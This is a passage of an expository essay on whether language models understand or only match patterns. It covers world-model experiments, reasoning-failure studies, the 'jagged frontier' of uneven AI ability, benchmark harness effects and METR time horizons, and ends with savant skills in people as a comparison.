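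The researchers then suppressed the ten strongest of these word-like activations at each point in the text. The model could still classify the sentiment of a passage and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Its performance on analogies, translation and multi-step questions fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. It did better on school mathematics when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

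The method used in these experiments finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Anthropic was studying its own models. There has been some outside scrutiny. *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, and the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's team developed its study partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their evidence concerns the concepts the model works with, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that a language model only stitches word sequences together.

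### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also predict very well from a badly wrong model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. The networks had to predict the next direction, much as Othello-GPT had to predict the next move.

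The networks learned the city by the usual standards. Their next turn was almost always legal, and a probe could recover their current position from their activations in more than 90% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

Vafa and colleagues doubted that these standards were strict enough, and they explain why with a simple game. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the state of the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. Testing whether a program tracks the grid therefore requires sequences of moves long enough to fill a column.

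They therefore devised two tests. The first checks whether a network allows the same onward journeys after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, as it should if its map is correct. The second checks whether it allows different journeys after routes that lead to different places. On the first test, where a perfect score is 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. A network trained on random wanderings scored 0.50, and was nearly perfect on the second test. But even its directions implied a map with streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Random errors did not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

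The difference between the two networks mattered when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones. The table gives the share of journeys that still reached the destination by legal turns.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
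| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The first network had learned good routes without learning how the streets connect, so it could not handle occasional road closures. A driver who knows the city could easily find another way.

The same tests support Li and colleagues' conclusion about Othello, but only for one of their networks. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both tests and kept playing legally when the researchers changed its moves. A second version, trained on about 112,000 games between expert players, failed both tests and broke down immediately when its moves were changed. The two had looked similar in earlier checks. The first network probably learned the rules more thoroughly because the random games were far more numerous and included many positions that no expert would enter.

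Chatbots showed the same weakness in a small logic puzzle about which of three people sits in which seat. When the clues determined every seat, GPT-4 was right every time. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about what could follow, and it scored only 0.21 on the first test. Vafa and colleagues ran these tests on models from 2024 and earlier, so the scores don't show how GPT-6 Astra would perform.

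### Planets without gravity

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to give it a little data on a new task and see how it fills the gaps. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner can do this only by making assumptions, so its guesses reveal what it assumes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network this way in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They first trained it to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. Then they trained it further on a few examples in which the answer was the force acting on a planet.

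According to Newton, the gravitational force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them. If the network had been using this law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to get the forces right. It got them badly wrong, and its answers implied a law that made no physical sense. With other samples of solar systems, its answers implied a different law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks.

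The researchers also returned to Othello, where two different boards sometimes allow exactly the same legal moves. When they trained Othello networks on new tasks, the networks tended to treat such boards as the same. So a network can store the whole board and still rely mainly on the part its original task required.

One could object that predicting an orbit does not require knowing about forces. Kepler's ellipses did not involve forces, and few people would dismiss his work as pattern matching. The test shows that the network lacked Newton's model, but it might have had something like Kepler's.

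Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that much of the network's failure came from how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. They had divided each axis of space into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones, and it never fully learned which were close together. Without accurate positions, it could not learn to calculate distances or learn a law that depends on them.

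Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With a long record of past positions, the network learned to fit ellipses. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer extend an ellipse and formed a representation of the force. This is possible because, under Newton's law, the next position over short intervals depends only on the last two.

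This is good evidence that learning to predict can lead a network to learn the underlying law. It also partly supports the sceptics, since the network learned the law only after people had removed an easier way to predict. A developer who trains a model on the whole internet can't remove the easier ways for every subject.

### Kiwis, rhymes and towers

Tests based only on models' answers can cover many more models, but they leave more room for interpretation. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple, added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems from a well-known set for schoolchildren. In one problem, repeated in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of those are slightly smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

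The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Several models subtracted five and answered 185. Every model did worse when problems contained such irrelevant details. Accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model, and by about 65 for the weakest.

Subtracting the small kiwis suggests that a model is following the wording of the problem instead of the situation it describes. In school problems, a phrase like "but five of them" usually introduces something to subtract, such as five rotten kiwis. However, pupils also learn that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, and some of them would presumably make the same mistake. Without results from people on the same problems, the test can't show that only machines make this error.

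*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) examines the gap between stating an idea and using it. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed about 40% of the time to produce an example of the concept or edit a text into one. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

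Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a few questions are enough to test a student because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways, and someone with one of those misunderstandings will get some of the questions wrong. A machine may misunderstand in ways that no examiner has anticipated, so a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a machine.

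Rhyme is a slightly unfair example, because a model that reads text as tokens has no direct access to how words sound. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o correctly classified its own word as not rhyming. The Spanish passage suggests that a model may also use one process to describe something and another to apply it. Its definitions and actions could then disagree without either being faked.

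The third test caused the most argument. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models increasingly long versions of the same puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 and ten need 1,023. The models solved short puzzles, but beyond a certain length their success rate collapsed to zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle made little difference.

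In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen argued that the test itself caused part of this collapse. Some towers required answers longer than the models could produce. In another puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat that held three, under rules about who could be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers counted the models as failing those versions. When Lawsen asked the models for a short program to print the moves for a tower of 15 discs, instead of the moves themselves, they could write it.

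*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) then repeated both puzzles, using only river crossings that have a solution. The models solved some crossings with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with towers of around eight discs, although the eight-disc solution takes 255 moves and fits easily within the output limits. Lawsen was therefore right about the river crossings but only partly right about the towers.

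Even the remaining failure does not show that the models misunderstood the tower, because a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long solution. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete three discs in 93% of attempts (0.99⁷), five discs in 73% and eight in 8%. The number of moves can't explain every result, however. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle the 31 moves for five discs but failed at a solvable river crossing with 11. They suspected that the training data contained few examples of river crossings of that size. If so, familiarity mattered more than difficulty, as one would expect from pattern matching.

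### Whether the failures persist in 2026

The scores in these three studies come from models released between 2023 and early 2025, and developers have since trained much stronger ones. More recent evidence suggests that some of the underlying weaknesses remain. In 2026, even the best of the models Wu and colleagues tested often treated senseless requests full of figures as if they made sense. Like GPT-4o with its rhyme, the models often had knowledge they failed to use. But Wu and colleagues used different tasks, selected because models failed them, so the rates can't be compared with those for kiwis or rhymes.

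Long answers seem to be less of an obstacle than they were. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was far longer than any answer in the tower test, and a computer could check each step. A model that gets such feedback can correct a mistake before it spoils the later steps, which the models in the tower test could not do. This makes it less likely that length alone sets a firm limit on these systems, but it doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would write out a thousand moves unaided.

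Giving the original questions to a current model would not settle the matter either, because the kiwi problem has appeared in many articles since 2024, and developers train models on articles. A model that now answers 190 may have learned to ignore irrelevant details, or may have learned the answer to this particular problem. A convincing repeat would need new problems that contain the same kind of irrelevant detail.

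### Fair comparisons between people and machines

The dispute over the puzzles is an example of a wider problem. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that researchers often compare people and machines under different conditions, then treat a difference in performance as a difference in underlying ability. For example, image-recognition programs confidently label some patterns that look like static or abstract shapes as, say, a bagel. People who can describe such a picture freely would never call it a bagel, but the programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "static" or "something that looks a bit like a bagel". When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people the same restriction, people picked the machine's label far more often than chance would predict.

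Unequal conditions can also favour people. In one set of experiments on sentences with nested clauses, the human participants had practised with feedback, while the language models had received no examples. Andrew Lampinen showed in 2022 that a model given a few examples in a short prompt could outperform the people.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes two ways of judging language models unfairly by human standards. One is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it failed, when the failure came from something irrelevant to that ability, such as an output limit. The other is to dismiss a success because the model used an unfamiliar method. Claude 3.5 Haiku does not add the way schoolchildren do, but if its two paths give the right answer for sums of every kind, its unfamiliar method is no reason to deny that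 it can really add.

Both warnings are sound, but someone could use the first to excuse any failure. Anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle should be able to name the obstacle, remove it and show that performance recovers. The explanation for the river-crossing failures passes this test, because the models succeeded once the researchers removed the impossible puzzles. The explanation for the Tower of Hanoi failures passes only in part, because the models still struggled with towers whose solutions fit within the output limit. The obstacle must also be separate from the ability being tested. An output limit meets this condition, but a distracting phrase about small kiwis does not.

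Test questions that appear in the training data inflate a model's score, as GPT-4's programming results suggested. Mitchell observes in The Yale Review that exams for people, such as the bar exam, are designed for candidates who have not memorised much of the internet, so a model's mark may predict less than a person's.

Researchers can estimate this effect by testing models on new questions of the same difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for the school arithmetic problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues altered. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both, so memorisation can't explain all of their success. But a model can solve new problems of a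 familiar type and still be misled by an irrelevant detail. It may have learned how to solve that type of problem without understanding the situation described.

### Which results separate the two explanations

A high score on ordinary questions cannot show whether a system understands or is matching patterns, because either can produce one. The Manhattan network found 97% of the shortest routes even though its map was wrong. A probe could also read the network's position from its activations, so a successful probe is not enough to show understanding either.

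The most informative experiments change something and check whether the network's answers change to match. If a network relied only on regularities in its training data, we wouldn't expect it to predict the right moves on an impossible Othello board or recover from an unfamiliar detour. Networks that do so have a working model of their small worlds. The swaps in Claude are weaker evidence of the same kind, because a substantial share of them failed and researchers have no complete record of Claude's world to check their findings against, as they do with a board.

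Subtracting the small kiwis is about as clear a sign of pattern matching. It shows that a phrase controlled the answer to that problem, but not that the model has no idea what a kiwi is. The collapse on tall towers is little evidence for either explanation, since a person who fully understood the puzzle would also slip somewhere in a thousand moves.

Most results on large language models fit a mixture of understanding and pattern matching. A model can represent a subject well and use that representation for some tasks, but answer others from a familiar phrase or a rule of thumb. In both the Spanish passage and the failed rhyme, a model had the relevant information but did not use it for everything that depended on it. The question of whether a language model understands therefore applies to a particular subject and kind of task. A tester can make progress on it by varying the facts and the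 wording of a problem separately. If the model understands the problem, its answer should change when the facts change but the wording stays familiar, and stay the same when only the wording changes.

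## How uneven the abilities of current AI systems are

If a language model understands some subjects and relies on surface patterns in others, its users will have trouble predicting where it will fail. A 2023 field experiment with management consultants showed how much this can harm their work, and introduced the usual term for the unevenness, the "jagged frontier".

### The consultants and the "jagged frontier"

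In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, about 7% of those at their level in the firm, to three groups. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and the third used GPT-4 and received videos and documents on how to use it well.

About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 tasks that ranged from listing ideas to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do useful work of this kind from simple instructions. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders scored their answers about 32% higher. (Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, gave the gain in quality as 40% in an early account, One Useful Thing's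 *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*.)

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but details in the accompanying notes from staff interviews changed the right answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the training material. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the drop from 84.5% is too large for that. The consultants with AI still received higher marks for the coherence of their writing, so a client might have found the wrong advice more convincing.

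Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. Their experiment shows that skilled people doing familiar work did not notice when the AI's help was making them worse. They designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would go wrong without careful guidance, so the experiment does not measure how often consultants meet such tasks.

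The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied the same word to the models themselves. In July 2024 he used "jagged intelligence" to describe how leading models could solve complex mathematics problems but struggled with "some very dumb problems". His example was a model that answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026) records in *Phrase*, a note on the term's history, that Mollick pointed out the consultant study three minutes later, and that Karpathy wondered whether he had come across it before. In people, by contrast, Karpathy said that knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood, as quoted by Metz.

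### A jaggedness index

Two examples of success and failure do not say how uneven a system is overall. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a number for it. Their method first puts every test on one human scale. If people average μ on a test with a standard deviation of σ (the usual measure of how widely their scores vary), a model that scores x gets

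z = (x − μ)/σ

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Some models score so far above people on some tests that one result would outweigh the rest, so Morris and colleagues limit z-scores to a range such as −3 to 3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all the tests.

They illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests, a mathematics contest marked out of 15 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

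| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual reasoning score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| z for mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z for visual reasoning | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| **J** | | | **1.50** | **0.91** |

With only two tests, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or 1.50 when calculated from the unrounded scores, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tests, and it is more even because it improved more on the test where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

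Morris and colleagues use the two tests only to show the arithmetic, and the result would not support much more. The mathematics row compares the models with experts. Compared with average adults, both models would presumably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise J to about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. The tests also have maximum scores, so a system with perfect marks on both would get 2.50 for mathematics and 1.57 for visual reasoning. Its J would be 0.47 even though it had made no mistakes.

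J measures the spread of a system's z-scores, so a low J is not a sign of ability. A system has a J of 0 if it is two standard deviations below people at every task, or two above at every task. A high J does not imply incompetence, since a system could be slightly better than people at some tasks and far better at others. Finding out whether a system is both highly able and badly incompetent requires looking at its highest and lowest z-scores as well as their spread.

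The index also depends on which tasks go into it. Morris and colleagues suggest lists based on mental abilities, on practical skills or on what people use AI for, and warn that too few categories can hide a weakness. They recommend testing models both with and without their tools, because tools can greatly change the results.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

The best example of such a change comes from a later version of the visual puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the still pictures of ARC-AGI-1 with small turn-based games in which a player has to try things out, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it. Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and it compares the number of actions a model uses on each level with the median among the people who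 completed that level.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context, which is the text available to it as it works.

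The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long history into a summary. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with this second harness at every reasoning-effort setting, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. In one series of runs, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

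OpenAI had tried much the same change on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after being puzzled by its low score. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see the moves still on record but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

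Much of the failure was therefore in remembering, not in working out how a game behaves. Researchers identified an obstacle, removed it and saw performance recover. It is harder to decide whether the obstacle is separate from the ability, because people who play these games use their own memory, and deciding what to remember is part of learning anything. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it defends a single harness as the fair way to compare models. OpenAI replies that its settings are the ones its customers use. Both positions are reasonable, since 62.7% is the better guide to what the model can do with minimal help and 99.9% is the better guide to what a customer gets.

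The human standard also calls for caution. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, which does not mean that each person solves every one. OpenAI, which has an interest in the matter, estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48%.

Several models have since come close to a perfect score. The table, taken from ARC Prize's *Results*, compares three of them with three smaller or cheaper models from October and November 2026. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of static puzzles.

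| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

The same list gives GPT-6 99.95%, which matches its result with OpenAI's context management, so the high scores in the last column probably come from harnesses of that kind. The smaller models may not have had the same help, but their results are still very uneven. Inkling 2 Small is almost as good as the leaders at the oldest puzzles but almost useless at the games. Models that do better on one test tend to do better on the others, as one would expect if there were a general factor, but a model that does well at puzzles with worked examples may still do badly at a game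 that has none.

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The ARC Prize games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. A developer could also write thousands of similar games and train a model on them, which would make a high score weaker evidence that the model can learn something new.

### Long tasks and short ones

Abilities are also uneven within a single field. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on a large set of tasks, many of them in programming, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that length of time. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which the curve predicts a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

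For GPT-5, METR's figures in August 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anyone who wanted the model to be fairly reliable therefore had to give it tasks less than a fifth as long. METR's curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success declines. The two published figures for GPT-5 imply that k is about 0.81, and the rest of the curve follows from that.

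| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | about 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | about 26% |

The first and last rows are only extrapolations from the other two, but they show how shallow the curve is. GPT-5 would fail at one in five tasks that take a person 25 minutes, yet complete about a quarter of those that take a full working day. A programmer who can finish a day's work unaided seldom fails at jobs that take less than half an hour.

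A model with a 50% chance of success at tasks of a given length may always succeed at half of them and never at the rest, or it may succeed at each of them on half of its attempts. Only the first is unevenness between tasks, and having the model repeat each task can show which is happening. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question had been equally hard for the model, it would have needed a 91% chance of answering each one correctly on each attempt to get this result. More likely, it could reliably answer many of the questions and had real trouble with some of the others.

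GPT-5's horizons are now far out of date. METR released a new version of its chart on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon, the models would still fail at half of such tasks.

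Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account of the update, warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR had to add much longer tasks, and it estimated how long they would take a person. A horizon measured in human hours is also a poor guide to tasks whose difficulty for a person doesn't depend on their length, such as judging whether an idea is good.

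### What makes the abilities uneven

Training data are one cause of this unevenness. Metz observes that the internet contains comparatively little about what happens in the physical world. Hardly anyone writes that a car has to be at the repair shop for a mechanic to fix it, because readers already know. But missing data can't be the whole explanation, since the internet is full of arithmetic and models still ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Dates and software version numbers in the training data may have caused that error, because 9.11 comes after 9.9 in both.

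Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is probably another cause. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that this kind of training may increase jaggedness, because it improves a model on particular goals, and that more varied text might reduce it. Results on METR's new tasks provide some support for the first hypothesis. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

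This pattern fits the idea that checkable rewards drive progress, but it also fits other explanations. Designing a good test may be harder than most programming, and the researchers who marked the designs had firm views about what makes a test useful. A stronger experiment would train two copies of one model, only one of them with checkable rewards, and compare how uneven their abilities become.

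Perception and movement have been weak points of AI systems since long before language models existed. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers needed far less computation for high-level reasoning than for seeing and moving, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at them, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent. People's sense of a task's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that does it.

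A robot-control test that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2026 partly fits his observation. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes how nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate program kept it balanced. All nine got full marks for steering it through a warehouse without moving any packages, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, could make it play a toy piano. But no model got a single piece of laundry into a washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Most of the trouble was in grasping. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms.

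A person asked to do the laundry by writing programs for a pair of three-fingered hands might not do much better, so these results exaggerate the gap. The software around the model matters here too. In a separate experiment, the company Robocurve had a model use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with better ones, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Moravec's paradox still describes where language models are weak, but it doesn't imply that they will stay weak there, and they are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 46.1 out of 100 on the humanoid test, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 71.0. Anthropic claims, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that its model Claude Fable 5.2 beat most AI systems built specifically to control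 robots when tested on a simulated two-armed robot.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored lasting memory at zero, and its absence probably also explains a good deal. A language model's parameters do not normally change during use, so it can avoid repeating a mistake only if the harness keeps a record and includes it in the model's input. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest evidence of how much this can matter, although those games are short compared with a job.

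### Whether the gaps are closing or moving

Many specific gaps have closed. Metz reported in April 2026 that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others had pointed out by early 2025 were gone, and quoted the economist Alex Imas: "the valleys in the technology are closing". No model could do the ARC-AGI-3 test when it was released, but six months later it hardly distinguished the best models from each other.

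Benchmarks are a biased sample of abilities, however. Researchers tend to publish tests that current models fail, and developers then work on whatever those tests measure. New tests therefore nearly always reveal a gap, and old ones nearly always show that a gap has closed, whatever is happening to untested abilities. The jaggedness index, J, is also biased because it limits how much a high score counts, so it can fall while the distance between abilities grows. Suppose a model is 6 standard deviations above people in mathematics and equal to them in vision, and its successor is 10 above in mathematics and 1 above in vision. The distance between the two abilities has grown from 6 to 9, but with a limit of 3 the mathematics score counts as 3 both times, so J falls from 1.5 to 1.

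Ordinary work is a better sample, because nobody selects it for being hard for machines. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its own index of general capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that models at OpenAI and Google complete far shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He adds that the length of tasks models completed with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These data may understate progress, because employees choose what to delegate. If they hand over harder tasks as the models improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability.

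Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but say a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself the abilities it lacked. For now, the gaps seem to be closing fastest where someone can state the goal exactly and check the result. This includes many tasks that looked like tests of general intelligence a year ago, such as learning a strange game without instructions. Progress is slower on work where people disagree about what a good result would be, or find out only months later whether they got one. Such work makes up a large part of most professional jobs. The same model can therefore look nearly complete to a mathematician and unreliable to a manager. Mollick, quoted by thezvi, called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

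## What human and animal minds show about uneven ability

Karpathy contrasted jagged AI models with people, whose abilities he said improve together. That is true on average, but some people have an extraordinary skill and severe difficulty with ordinary tasks, and many animals do one thing extremely well and most other things poorly. These cases show which kinds of unevenness are unique to machines, and how easily observers misjudge a mind unlike their own.

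### Savant skills

Kim Peek, who inspired the main character of the film *Rain Man*, knew thousands of books by heart but could not button his own clothes. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert, who studied him, reported that Peek took what people said so literally that he slid down in his chair when his father asked him to lower his voice in a restaurant. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives Peek as an example of savant syndrome, which combines a cognitive or developmental disability with at least one skill far above average.

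These skills usually fall into the five areas listed in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*: art, music, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial skill. Often the skill is remarkable mainly compared with the person's other abilities. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* uses "prodigious" for skills that would be exceptional in anyone, such as those of the artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws minutely detailed cityscapes from memory.

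A savant skill can involve more than memorised facts. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* describes people who have seen only a limited number of calendars but can name the weekday of a date such as 31 July 1914, which was a Friday. They can also work backwards and list years in which March begins on a Friday, such as 2013, 2019 and 2024. This is possible because the calendar follows regular rules. An ordinary year lasts 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves on by one weekday each year, or by two if a 29 February comes in between. Calendar calculators seem to pick up such rules without being taught and without consciously following a procedure. They have a working model of a small domain, much as Othello-GPT had a model of its board.

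Other people with exceptional memories seem to miss the rules in what they memorise. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria spent years studying Solomon Shereshevsky, who could recall long tables of numbers years after seeing them. Shereshevsky once memorised a table with the rows 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5, 3 4 5 6 and so on, apparently without noticing the pattern. *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited* attributes his memory to savant syndrome and reports that he had severe difficulty with categories, abstractions and metaphors. The paper's only other subject is a character in a short story, and its diagnosis of Shereshevsky is speculative because it relies on old records of a man nobody can now examine.

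*Explaining and inducing savant skills* proposes that a savant's strengths and weaknesses have the same cause. In this theory, most people's brains turn raw details into concepts before anything reaches consciousness, while savants have access to the details themselves. This would explain why a savant could remember every number in a table but miss the pattern in them. The theory fits less well with savants who can name the weekday of a given date, because they have found a pattern that most people never notice.

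Many autistic people object to the idea of savant syndrome. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, the term replaced "idiot savant", an offensive label that became a stereotype of autistic people in general. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* cites estimates that about half of savants are autistic but only 10% to 30% of autistic people have exceptional abilities. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses does not recognise the syndrome. Joseph Straus argued in 2014 that people should see it as part of the normal variation in human ability, rather than as a disability joined to a superhuman skill.

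His objection limits what savants can show about intelligence. Peek had trouble with buttons because of poor coordination, which is weak evidence about how well he could reason. Listing a person's most impressive skill beside their most visible difficulty can make almost anyone look paradoxical. Still, knowing thousands of books is different from being able to manage an ordinary day, and Peek depended on his father for much of his daily life.

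### Face blindness and the double dissociation

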